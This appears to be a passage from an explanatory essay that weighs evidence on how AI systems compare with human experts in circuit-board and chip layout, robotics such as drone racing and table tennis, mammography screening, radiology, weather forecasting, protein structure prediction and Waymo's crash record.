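Both boards worked without a redesign. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the memory ran at full speed, Linux started without warnings, and the computer handled a camera, high-definition video and a network connection at the same time. Several copies behaved the same way. These tests are much stronger evidence than a design-rule check, because badly routed memory lines often prevent a computer from starting.

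However, Quilter had already ruled out some of the usual causes of failure. Its engineers first built both boards from the original human layouts, which confirmed that the circuit, the parts and the converted files were sound. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the layout, but a worse guide to how often a new design would work first time, because a new product would have no working human layout to test first.

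A memory controller can also compensate for small flaws in the traces, so a board can start successfully even when it is close to failing. Quilter still had to measure that margin, along with heat, electromagnetic interference, long-term reliability and variation across larger numbers of boards. The project shows that Quilter's engineers and software together could produce a working computer, but not that the layout was as good as the human original.

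### EEBench and earlier tests of AI agents

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could turn a schematic into a fully routed board in KiCad. Posch (2026) reports in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* that Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench, a test of AI agents on electrical engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5 did about as well but was slower and more expensive.

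The developers of atopile run EEBench. Their software describes circuit boards in code, partly so that AI agents can work on them, so they have an interest in agents doing well. But they concluded that agents were a long way from replacing hardware engineers. Layout is only one of the steps involved, so 69.3% is not the share of boards that Astra can lay out. Posch also gives no human score, and notes that most real boards must cope with unusual conditions and pass strict tests and reviews by several engineers before production.

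The CADET tests included Astra but covered only routing, and the independent tests that cover more of the design process used earlier models. *EDA Bench*, whose results date from May 2026, gives an agent a written description of a board and asks for a complete KiCad project. The agent has to choose the parts, design the circuit and lay it out. A program extracts the copper from the finished board and runs a simulation to check whether the right signals appear at its connectors, so different designs can earn full marks.

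All 35 of the original human boards scored 100%, as expected, because the test's developers used those boards to define correct behaviour. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 4.58%, although the agents could search the web, where the original designs were public. A single serious fault, such as a short circuit, limits the score for the whole board, so this result does not mean that 95% of each board was wrong. The best agent produced 21 projects that the grader could read. With less reasoning effort, the same model produced 35 readable projects but scored 2.79%, so a readable file was a poor sign of a working circuit.

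Agents had trouble even with schematics, the step before layout. In Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench*, an agent operating KiCad through its screen completed four of 25 schematic tasks. All four were changes to a single component in an existing schematic, and the agent failed all 16 tasks that required starting from scratch. Astra may do much better on both tests, but we can't tell how much better from a higher score on EEBench, because the tasks are different.

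### OrthoRoute, a router for one kind of board

Brian Benchoff had a circuit board with thousands of nets. Routing it by hand would have taken months, and ordinary autorouters could not finish it, so he wrote OrthoRoute, which runs on a graphics processor. Papp (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Autorouter Handles Monstrous PCB Designs*, explains that OrthoRoute puts all the components on the top layer and fills the layers below with a grid of horizontal and vertical traces. It then joins the traces with vias that pass through only some of the layers.

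This regular structure makes the search manageable, but it rules out many ordinary boards. OrthoRoute cannot handle components with legs that go through the board, as many connectors have. A simple two-layer board has little room for its grid, and vias between selected layers add to the cost. Benchoff thinks the program is useful to a handful of people at most, and warns that it is no more trustworthy than other autorouters. The number of nets alone does not decide whether people or programs do better. A program may route thousands of nets on a regular board with many layers, but fail on a much smaller board with awkward parts and little space.

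### Why chips are different

OrthoRoute's method comes from FPGAs, chips whose internal connections a customer can set after manufacture. Software normally chooses those connections and also places and routes most of the circuitry on other digital chips. A modern chip can have billions of transistors, so nobody could draw all of its wiring by hand.

Digital chips also suit automation better than boards do. Most of their logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits of matching height that fit together in rows. The manufacturer supplies data on each cell's delay and power use, so software can calculate, before anyone builds the chip, whether each signal will arrive within the window of time the circuit needs to work. Chips also have many layers of wiring, while boards have fewer and combine parts of many shapes from different companies. The product's case often determines where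 a board's connectors go.

Chip companies also have more reason to write their requirements down, because remaking a faulty chip can cost millions of dollars and many designs use the same cells and rules. By contrast, *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) identifies a shortage of data and poor links with existing design tools as obstacles to using generative AI for boards.

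People still guide chip-layout software by setting the timing targets and planning the overall arrangement, and they often lay out analogue circuits by hand. Engineers have also traditionally positioned the macros (large blocks such as memories) before software placed the much smaller standard cells around them.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could place macros as well as engineers or better. Google later named it AlphaChip. Its neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time, another method places the standard cells, and the program receives a reward based on

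cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where a lower cost earns a higher reward. Congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be, density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and λ and γ set the weight of each. The program uses this estimate because a full analysis of power and timing would take too long to repeat throughout training. It also trains on other chip blocks first, so that it does not have to learn each new one from nothing.

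The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers in power use, speed and area. The comparison used unpublished blocks from Google's TPU chips, so outsiders could not repeat it.

Critics argued that older methods did better than Google's. A group inside Google reached this conclusion in a 2022 paper that the company declined to publish. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's public code and tested it. It generally did worse than a commercial program from Cadence and than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s.

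Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps one that raises the cost by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ / T).

The "temperature" T starts high and gradually falls. A change that raises the cost by 2 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 4, but only a 14% chance when T is 1. The program can therefore move away from a poor arrangement early on and settle into a good one later.

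Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, another supplier of design software, also argued that the *Nature* paper left out important details, including that AlphaChip's input contained cell positions from commercial software. Google replied that these positions only helped to group the cells and that the results did not depend on them.

In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean published a longer reply. They objected that the San Diego team had skipped the training on other blocks, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on circuits that used older manufacturing technology. These objections are serious, since a program that depends on earlier training should have it in a fair test. But Google did not release its own pre-trained network until September 2024, after the San Diego team had run its tests.

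*Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum in 2024 with more detail about the method. Kahng wrote a favourable commentary to accompany the paper but retracted the commentary in 2023. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, which is evidence that its engineers find the program useful, but not that it beats every alternative. The two sides still disagree about whether the outside tests were fair.

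Much of the dispute is about which program places macros best, so even if the critics are right, it would not follow that people outperform software. The claim that AlphaChip beats engineers still rests mainly on Google's comparisons with its own staff. An independent test would need modern chip blocks that anyone can inspect, a fully trained AlphaChip, and engineers equipped with good commercial software.

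## Robots in racing, table tennis and housework

Robots have to act on real objects, using sensors that make errors and motors that respond late, while a chip-layout program can try thousands of arrangements in software. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

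The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for many millions of years, so natural selection has refined these skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow at it, so machines have less to match. People can also write down the steps of a calculation but cannot describe how they catch a ball, so early programmers had little to copy for physical skills.

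If this explanation is right, machines should generally master recent skills before ancient ones. Early success at an ancient skill such as running, or long failure at a recent one, would be evidence against it. Circuit-board layout is at most about a century old, and people still lead on large boards. A rival explanation is that machines do best where they can practise easily and get an exact score for every attempt. If that is right, robots should become good at racing before laundry, however old the skills are.

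### Swift and the reality gap

In drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show live video from its camera. Humans did not evolve to do this, so a machine's victory is weak evidence about evolved skills. But racing does test whether a trained program can handle real air, motors and cameras.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, an autonomous drone with two main parts. One estimates the drone's position and speed from a camera, a motion sensor and a map of the gates. The other, a small neural network, turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with

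reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash.

The progress term measures how much closer the drone has come to the next gate. The view term rewards keeping that gate in front of the camera, and the smoothness term discourages jerky commands. The crash penalty is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space. The simulator ran 100 drones at once and completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation.

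A controller that flies perfectly in a simulator can still crash a real drone, because simulated air, motors and cameras never exactly match the real ones. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap. Robin Ferede of Delft University of Technology told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that his team's early controllers crashed for this reason, and that the gap remained however much they improved their model.

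Kaufmann's team used data from the real drone to correct the simulator. They flew the drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position, which showed how far its own estimates drifted and how its motion differed from the simulator's predictions. For example, if the simulator predicted an acceleration of 30 m/s² in a hard turn and the real drone managed 27, the corrected simulator would subtract about 3 m/s² in similar states. The team then trained the network for another 20 million steps with these corrections. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three alternative methods that lacked this data could not complete a lap.

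The autonomous drone Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. All three were champions who had a week to practise on the track. A competitor equal to its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so this record does not show that Swift was better. However, its fastest time was half a second faster than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses were due to collisions, and in the other two it was slower.

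The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, but the conditions were not quite equal. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, a drone travels 0.9 metres during Swift's reaction time and 4.8 metres during a pilot's. Swift could also measure its own acceleration, which the pilots could not feel. However, the pilots' cameras sent four times as many images per second as Swift's.

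Human pilots could hit a gate at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had never trained to recover from a crash. Swift also relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that a later drone also depended on its surroundings. It beat professionals in a hall with tracking cameras but was only competitive with a champion in a hall without them.

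### Races without tracking cameras

A drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking, even for preparation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft, which used one camera and a motion sensor. The team varied the simulated drone's properties, such as drag and motor response, by as much as half, rather than measuring the reality gap precisely. A network that can fly all these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one. The simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not model errors in the drone's vision.

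The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in single knockout races. A drone evenly matched with the pilots would win all three races one time in eight. The pilots failed to finish the first two races, and the official results give neither side a finishing time in the final, though Ferede told ESA that his team's drone crossed the line first. The drone's speed is better evidence of its ability than its three wins. Its best knockout time was 16.59 seconds, while the fastest pilot in those rounds took 19.14. Two other autonomous drones raced pilots in the quarter-finals, and neither drone finished.

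The Delft drone was less reliable when it flew faster. A cautious version of its controller completed 38 of 43 flights, while the version that won the time trial completed five of seven. The drone could not detect other drones, and flew into one during a separate four-drone race. It also relied on rectangular gates, while people adapt to new shapes without training.

In January 2026, Minchan Kim won the next human-against-machine final, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi by five races to four. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that the TII team had recorded the fastest autonomous lap, using the same kinds of sensor as the Delft drone. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), TII's own account of its defeat, reports that Kim often let the machine lead and flew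 cleanly until it crashed. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A TII researcher attributed some of autonomous drones' difficulties to changes in lighting and disturbed air from nearby drones.

The strongest result for machines used external tracking. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) taught drones to avoid collisions by training them against older versions of themselves and against drones trained by other methods. In simulated four-drone races, drones that had learned to fly alone collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

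Schaepper raced the new drones five times one-on-one and four times against three at once, and an autonomous drone won every race. In the one-on-one races, the drones always finished, while he completed only 53% of the course on average, often crashing as he tried to catch up. But cameras around the track gave the drones their own and their rivals' positions, while Schaepper had only his video. Kaufmann and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had called such comparisons unfair.

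The drones were faster and more reliable than a champion when they were given exact positions. When they had only a camera and a motion sensor, they were still fast but crashed too often to win consistently, which suggests that their main remaining weakness is perception rather than control.

### Table tennis

In table tennis, the robot also faces an opponent who tries to make it miss. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeepMind robot arm on rails that competed against 29 people it had never played. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the most advanced, which puts it at the level of a good amateur.

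Sony's robot Ace is much stronger. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* describes its first opponents as five elite players, with more than ten years' experience and about 20 hours of training a week, and two members of Japan's professional league. The matches followed official rules. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* gives the scores in games and the results of a second round:

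| Robot and date | Opponents | Matches won | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 | Beginners to advanced players | 13 of 29 | – |
| Ace, April 2025 | Elite | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ace, April 2025 | Professional | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Ace, December 2025 | Elite | 2 of 2 | – |
| Ace, December 2025 | Professional | 1 of 2 | – |

Sony says Ace beat professionals again in March 2026 (Onmanorama, *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players*, 2026). The company has evidence that Ace can beat some professionals, but not that it is superhuman, because the robot has not played a series against the world's best players.

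Part of Ace's strength comes from its equipment. It has an arm with eight joints, nine cameras around the court and three systems that measure spin. Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* reports that it locates the ball 200 times a second, with a delay of about ten milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels only 10 cm between measurements. Peter Dürr, who led the project, acknowledges that professionals are still better at finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses during a match.

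Humanoid robots are further behind. In August 2026, one rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in a staged, unscored demonstration at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots in the table-tennis event could not see the ball themselves and relied on ten cameras around the table.

### Running records

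In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes. Outlook India's *Humanoid Half-Marathon 2026* (2026) attributes the robot's time to a post by the district that hosted the race. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19, but a person was steering it, and the scoring favoured robots that ran autonomously. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the robots ran autonomously.

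Humanoid robots improved greatly at the half marathon in one year. The 2025 winner took two hours and 40 minutes, and *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that only six of the 21 robots that started finished. In August 2026, another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it then hit a padded wall.

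Running is an ancient skill, so these times count against the simplest form of the evolutionary explanation. They are weaker evidence against a version that stresses perception, because running on a prepared road or track requires little perception. Speed alone is also an odd measure of intelligence, since motorcycles have been faster than people for more than a century. The new achievement is keeping a two-legged machine balanced at that speed.

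### Laundry and unfamiliar homes

No robot has shown that it can do ordinary housework as dependably as a competent adult. In late 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford University, tested programs on 50 simulated household tasks, from picking up rubbish to putting away Halloween decorations. People had first recorded 10,000 demonstrations, about 1,200 hours in total, by steering the simulated robot through these tasks. The winning program learned from the recordings and scored 26%, according to its developers Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025). Unfinished tasks earned partial credit, so it completed at most about a quarter of its attempts.

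In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, reported that a two-armed robot on wheels, using a model called π0.5, had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were not in the model's training data. The model had learned from about 400 hours of data from similar robots working in about 100 places, and from much more data of other kinds. The robot could put dishes in a sink and clothes in a basket, but it had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

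Laundry robots have become much faster. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels but needed about 25 minutes for each. When Physical Intelligence tested a newer model in November 2025, it counted a T-shirt as a success only if the robot folded and stacked it within 200 seconds. Most people need much less time. The company also reported that the robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours nonstop. This is more informative than a video of one folded shirt, which even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time could produce, but the company chose the home and the example.

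Demonstrations can also hide how much a person is helping. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the home robot Neo in October 2025, an employee of its maker, 1X, controlled it through a headset. Even so, Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A fair trial would take place in homes the developer had not chosen and report the success rate, the time per task and every human intervention.

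### Why racing is easier to learn than housework

Practice is much faster in a simulator. At 50 decisions a second, a real drone would need 23 days of continuous flying to complete Swift's first 100 million training steps, with repairs after every bad crash. A robot that needs three minutes to fold a shirt can make 480 attempts a day. It would need about 28 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. A hundred robots would need three and a half months, and people would have to crumple the shirts again after each attempt.

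Housework is also harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a plate, but a shirt can bend anywhere, so even a crude model of it as a 20 × 20 grid of points needs 1,200. Small errors in friction or stiffness also change how the shirt falls. The forces of air on a drone are difficult to model too, but 50 seconds of flight data were enough to correct Swift's simulator for one drone on one track. A home contains hundreds of objects, and each may need its own correction.

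Fragile objects require a sense of touch. If two fingers each press on an object of mass m with force F, friction can hold it only if

F ≥ mg / (2μ),

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ measures how well the fingers grip. A plastic cup of water weighing 200 grams needs about 2 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5. If the cup is wet and μ drops to 0.2, it needs 4.9. Suppose the cup collapses at 4 newtons. The same grip now has no safe force, and the robot must support the cup from below. A camera cannot measure μ directly. People feel an object start to slip and adjust at once, and with numbed fingertips they fumble even at lighting a match. Many robot grippers have little or no such feedback.

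Software can also score a race exactly, because it can detect whether a drone passed through a gate and measure how long it took. Whether a room is tidy depends on what its owner wants, much as the quality of a circuit board depends on preferences that engineers rarely write down. Physical Intelligence had people label its laundry robot's attempts as successes or failures, and take control to correct some of its mistakes. This works, but more practice requires more human labour.

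All this fits the rival explanation better than the evolutionary one, although both could be true. Robots improved at racing first because it was easier for them to practise. Evolution may still explain why people have such good hands and rarely notice how much their hands do.

### Limits of bodies and limits of learning

Letting a skilled person control the same robot can help show whether hardware or learning limits its performance. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, people could complete the tasks with the simulated robot that the programs used, so its body was good enough and the programs' low scores reflect what they had failed to learn. Neo was slow even under human control, which suggests that the problem is its body or its controls. The controls could slow it because the headset gives the operator a delayed picture and little sense of touch.

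Sometimes a robot's hardware prevents it from doing a task. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its robots on household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed, including washing a greasy pan and turning a sock the right way out. The robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. They could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because their grippers were too wide for the sleeves. A narrower gripper might solve that problem, but it would probably do little to help a robot that keeps opening and closing the same drawer.

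## Medicine, weather, protein structure and driving

Clinical trials and crash records count outcomes such as cancers and injuries, so they come closer than robot demonstrations and exam scores to showing whether an AI system improves results in everyday use. However, the system is often compared with a pair of doctors, an older program, a laboratory experiment, or a driver whose car brakes automatically, rather than with an unaided person.

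### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could safely take over some of this reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

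In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. This should take about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

The radiologists could see the risk scores while they worked. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on. They were supposed to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sixteen radiologists took part, nearly all with more than five years' experience, and they rolled dice before each session to decide which group's images to read.

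*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after at least two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
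| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under a criterion set in advance, AI support would pass if the trial could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support passed.

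The trial covered in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) does not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. The article reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no reduction.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, in the other group. Chance would not easily explain that difference, but sensitivity can also rise through overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two more years, and some might never have caused harm.

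The types of cancer make this less worrying. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade of these. The next round of screening would give more evidence, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI had found them early. The trial has not shown whether using AI reduces deaths.

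At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images in MASAI, so the trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. It is very good evidence for that comparison, but it used one AI program, one make of X-ray machine and a small group of mostly experienced readers. NHS England is now testing a similar arrangement, with one specialist plus AI for most images, in a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*).

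### Mammography programs without a radiologist

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing a program alone. Two radiologists and a program read the same women's images, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the program plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the program alone found 0.98 times as many (95% range 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases and decided whom to recall.

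Programs look better than this in laboratory comparisons. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast imaging, reports that one program working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. In its pooled results, programs scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 on area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a random image with cancer as more suspicious than a random image without it. Programs and radiologists performed about equally when researchers instead used radiologists' original decisions from routine screening.

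Radiologists' decisions in routine screening are a better human baseline than their readings in laboratory studies. Laboratory studies usually include a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answers. The evidence suggests that the best AI programs for reading mammograms perform about as well as a working radiologist, or somewhat better, which is high-human at most.

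### Radiologists against general models

Transpara is a narrow program. General models have done much worse at reading medical images, although they are catching up. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays and scans, each with one clear diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%.

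Experienced radiologists chose the cases partly because they had met such problems in their own practice, which probably favoured the humans. Within about three months, Datta reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a Google model had overtaken the trainees.

A second version in 2026 had 200 cases and took confidence into account. A correct answer with full confidence earned 10 points, a wrong one with full confidence lost 10, and "I don't know" scored zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The best models and the radiologists made nearly the same number of correct diagnoses.

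Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had said "I don't know" for half of its mistakes, it would have scored 800. Radiologists' remaining lead on this test therefore comes largely from knowing when they might be wrong, which matters in a hospital because another doctor can check the cases they are unsure about.

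Some claims that models have matched radiologists rest on uncertain labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) tested four general models on *CheXpert*, a collection of chest X-rays whose test images have labels from several radiologists, and compared them with three other radiologists. In one task, spotting tubes, pacemakers and similar devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 where the labellers agreed. Where the labellers often disagreed, the radiologists scored 0.72, slightly below the models' 0.76. Combining the two kinds of image understates the difference between radiologists and models on the clear cases.

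General models do better when they can read a patient's whole record. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten of them on hospital patients, using diagnoses from panels of the most senior doctors as the correct answers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than ordinary expert panels, which did better than the doctors on the ward. But the models had the radiologists' written reports as well as the images. Most models' scores dropped when the researchers made the reports unreadable, so part of their success came from the radiologists' interpretations.

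### Weather forecasts

No unaided person could produce a modern global forecast. In the 1910s, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate six hours of weather by hand. The work took weeks, and he predicted an enormous rise in air pressure when the pressure had barely changed. AI forecasting systems therefore compete with physics-based software, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture.

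A small error in the starting conditions can lead to a very different forecast, so weather centres run the software many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 forecasts show rain in Paris on Friday, the estimated chance of rain is about 30%.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2024, produces an ensemble without solving those equations. It starts with the last two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and a field of random noise. A neural network removes the noise in stages, leaving a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. GenCast then uses this state to predict the next one, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and each takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

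DeepMind compared GenCast with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best of its kind. The main measure was

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|,

where x and x′ are forecasts from the ensemble, y is what happened, and lower is better. Suppose three forecasts give 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 21. The average error is 1.67 and the average difference between forecasts, counting each one's zero difference from itself, is 1.78. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. Three identical forecasts of 20 °C would score 1, because they were too confident.

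GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time. The combinations are not independent, since tomorrow's temperature at one height is closely related to the temperature just above it. The test also used weather from 2019, and ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid twice as fine, but GenCast's advantage was broad enough to be convincing.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operating an AI model called AIFS in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It reports that the AI ensemble beats its physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures, while using far less energy. The centre still runs both, partly because the physics-based forecasts use a finer grid, with a spacing of about 9 km compared with about 31 km for the AI ensemble.

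These AI models also depend on the software they outperform. They were trained on decades of past weather that ECMWF reconstructed by combining observations with its physics model, and they still start each forecast from such a combination. Rare events are another weakness. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that ECMWF's physics model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several AI models, though GenCast was not among them. A model trained on past weather has few examples of conditions beyond the old records.

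### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape affects what the protein does. Biologists usually determine the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold 2, the version that transformed the field, first finds similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these proteins, they are probably in contact, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate how every pair of positions relates, places the amino acids in space, and refines the result by feeding it back in several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure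 is.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regarded scores above about 90 as comparable with experimental results. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

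The other teams combined software with expert judgement, so AlphaFold clearly beat the best people could do with the tools of the time. The contest could not show whether AlphaFold was more accurate than laboratory methods, because it treated the laboratory structures as the correct answers, just as an image test treats its official labels. In 2022, Nicholas Fowler and Mike Williamson used an independent measure of accuracy to compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that examines proteins in solution. AlphaFold's predictions tended to be more accurate, except for some flexible proteins.

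High-quality crystal structures are still more reliable than AlphaFold's predictions. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with X-ray data in 2023. Even the predictions with the highest confidence scores had errors about twice as large as the differences between good experimental structures, and about 10% of these predictions had serious errors. A biologist can use a prediction to plan an experiment, but anyone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket in a protein should first check the pocket experimentally.

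### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without a driver in several American cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results:

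| Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury | 85% fewer |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Injury crashes with cyclists and with motorcyclists | 82% fewer |

Waymo employees wrote the company's paper, so an outside check matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which largely overlap with the miles in that paper.

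Crash rates for driverless cars and people were hard to compare, mainly because people leave many crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this was 68% below the human rate, so people driving the same distance would have had about 200 crashes.

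The researchers used judgement in choosing which crashes to count, but only a large error, about 136 missed reportable crashes, would reverse the result. The human count includes only reported crashes, so the real gap could be larger. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes.

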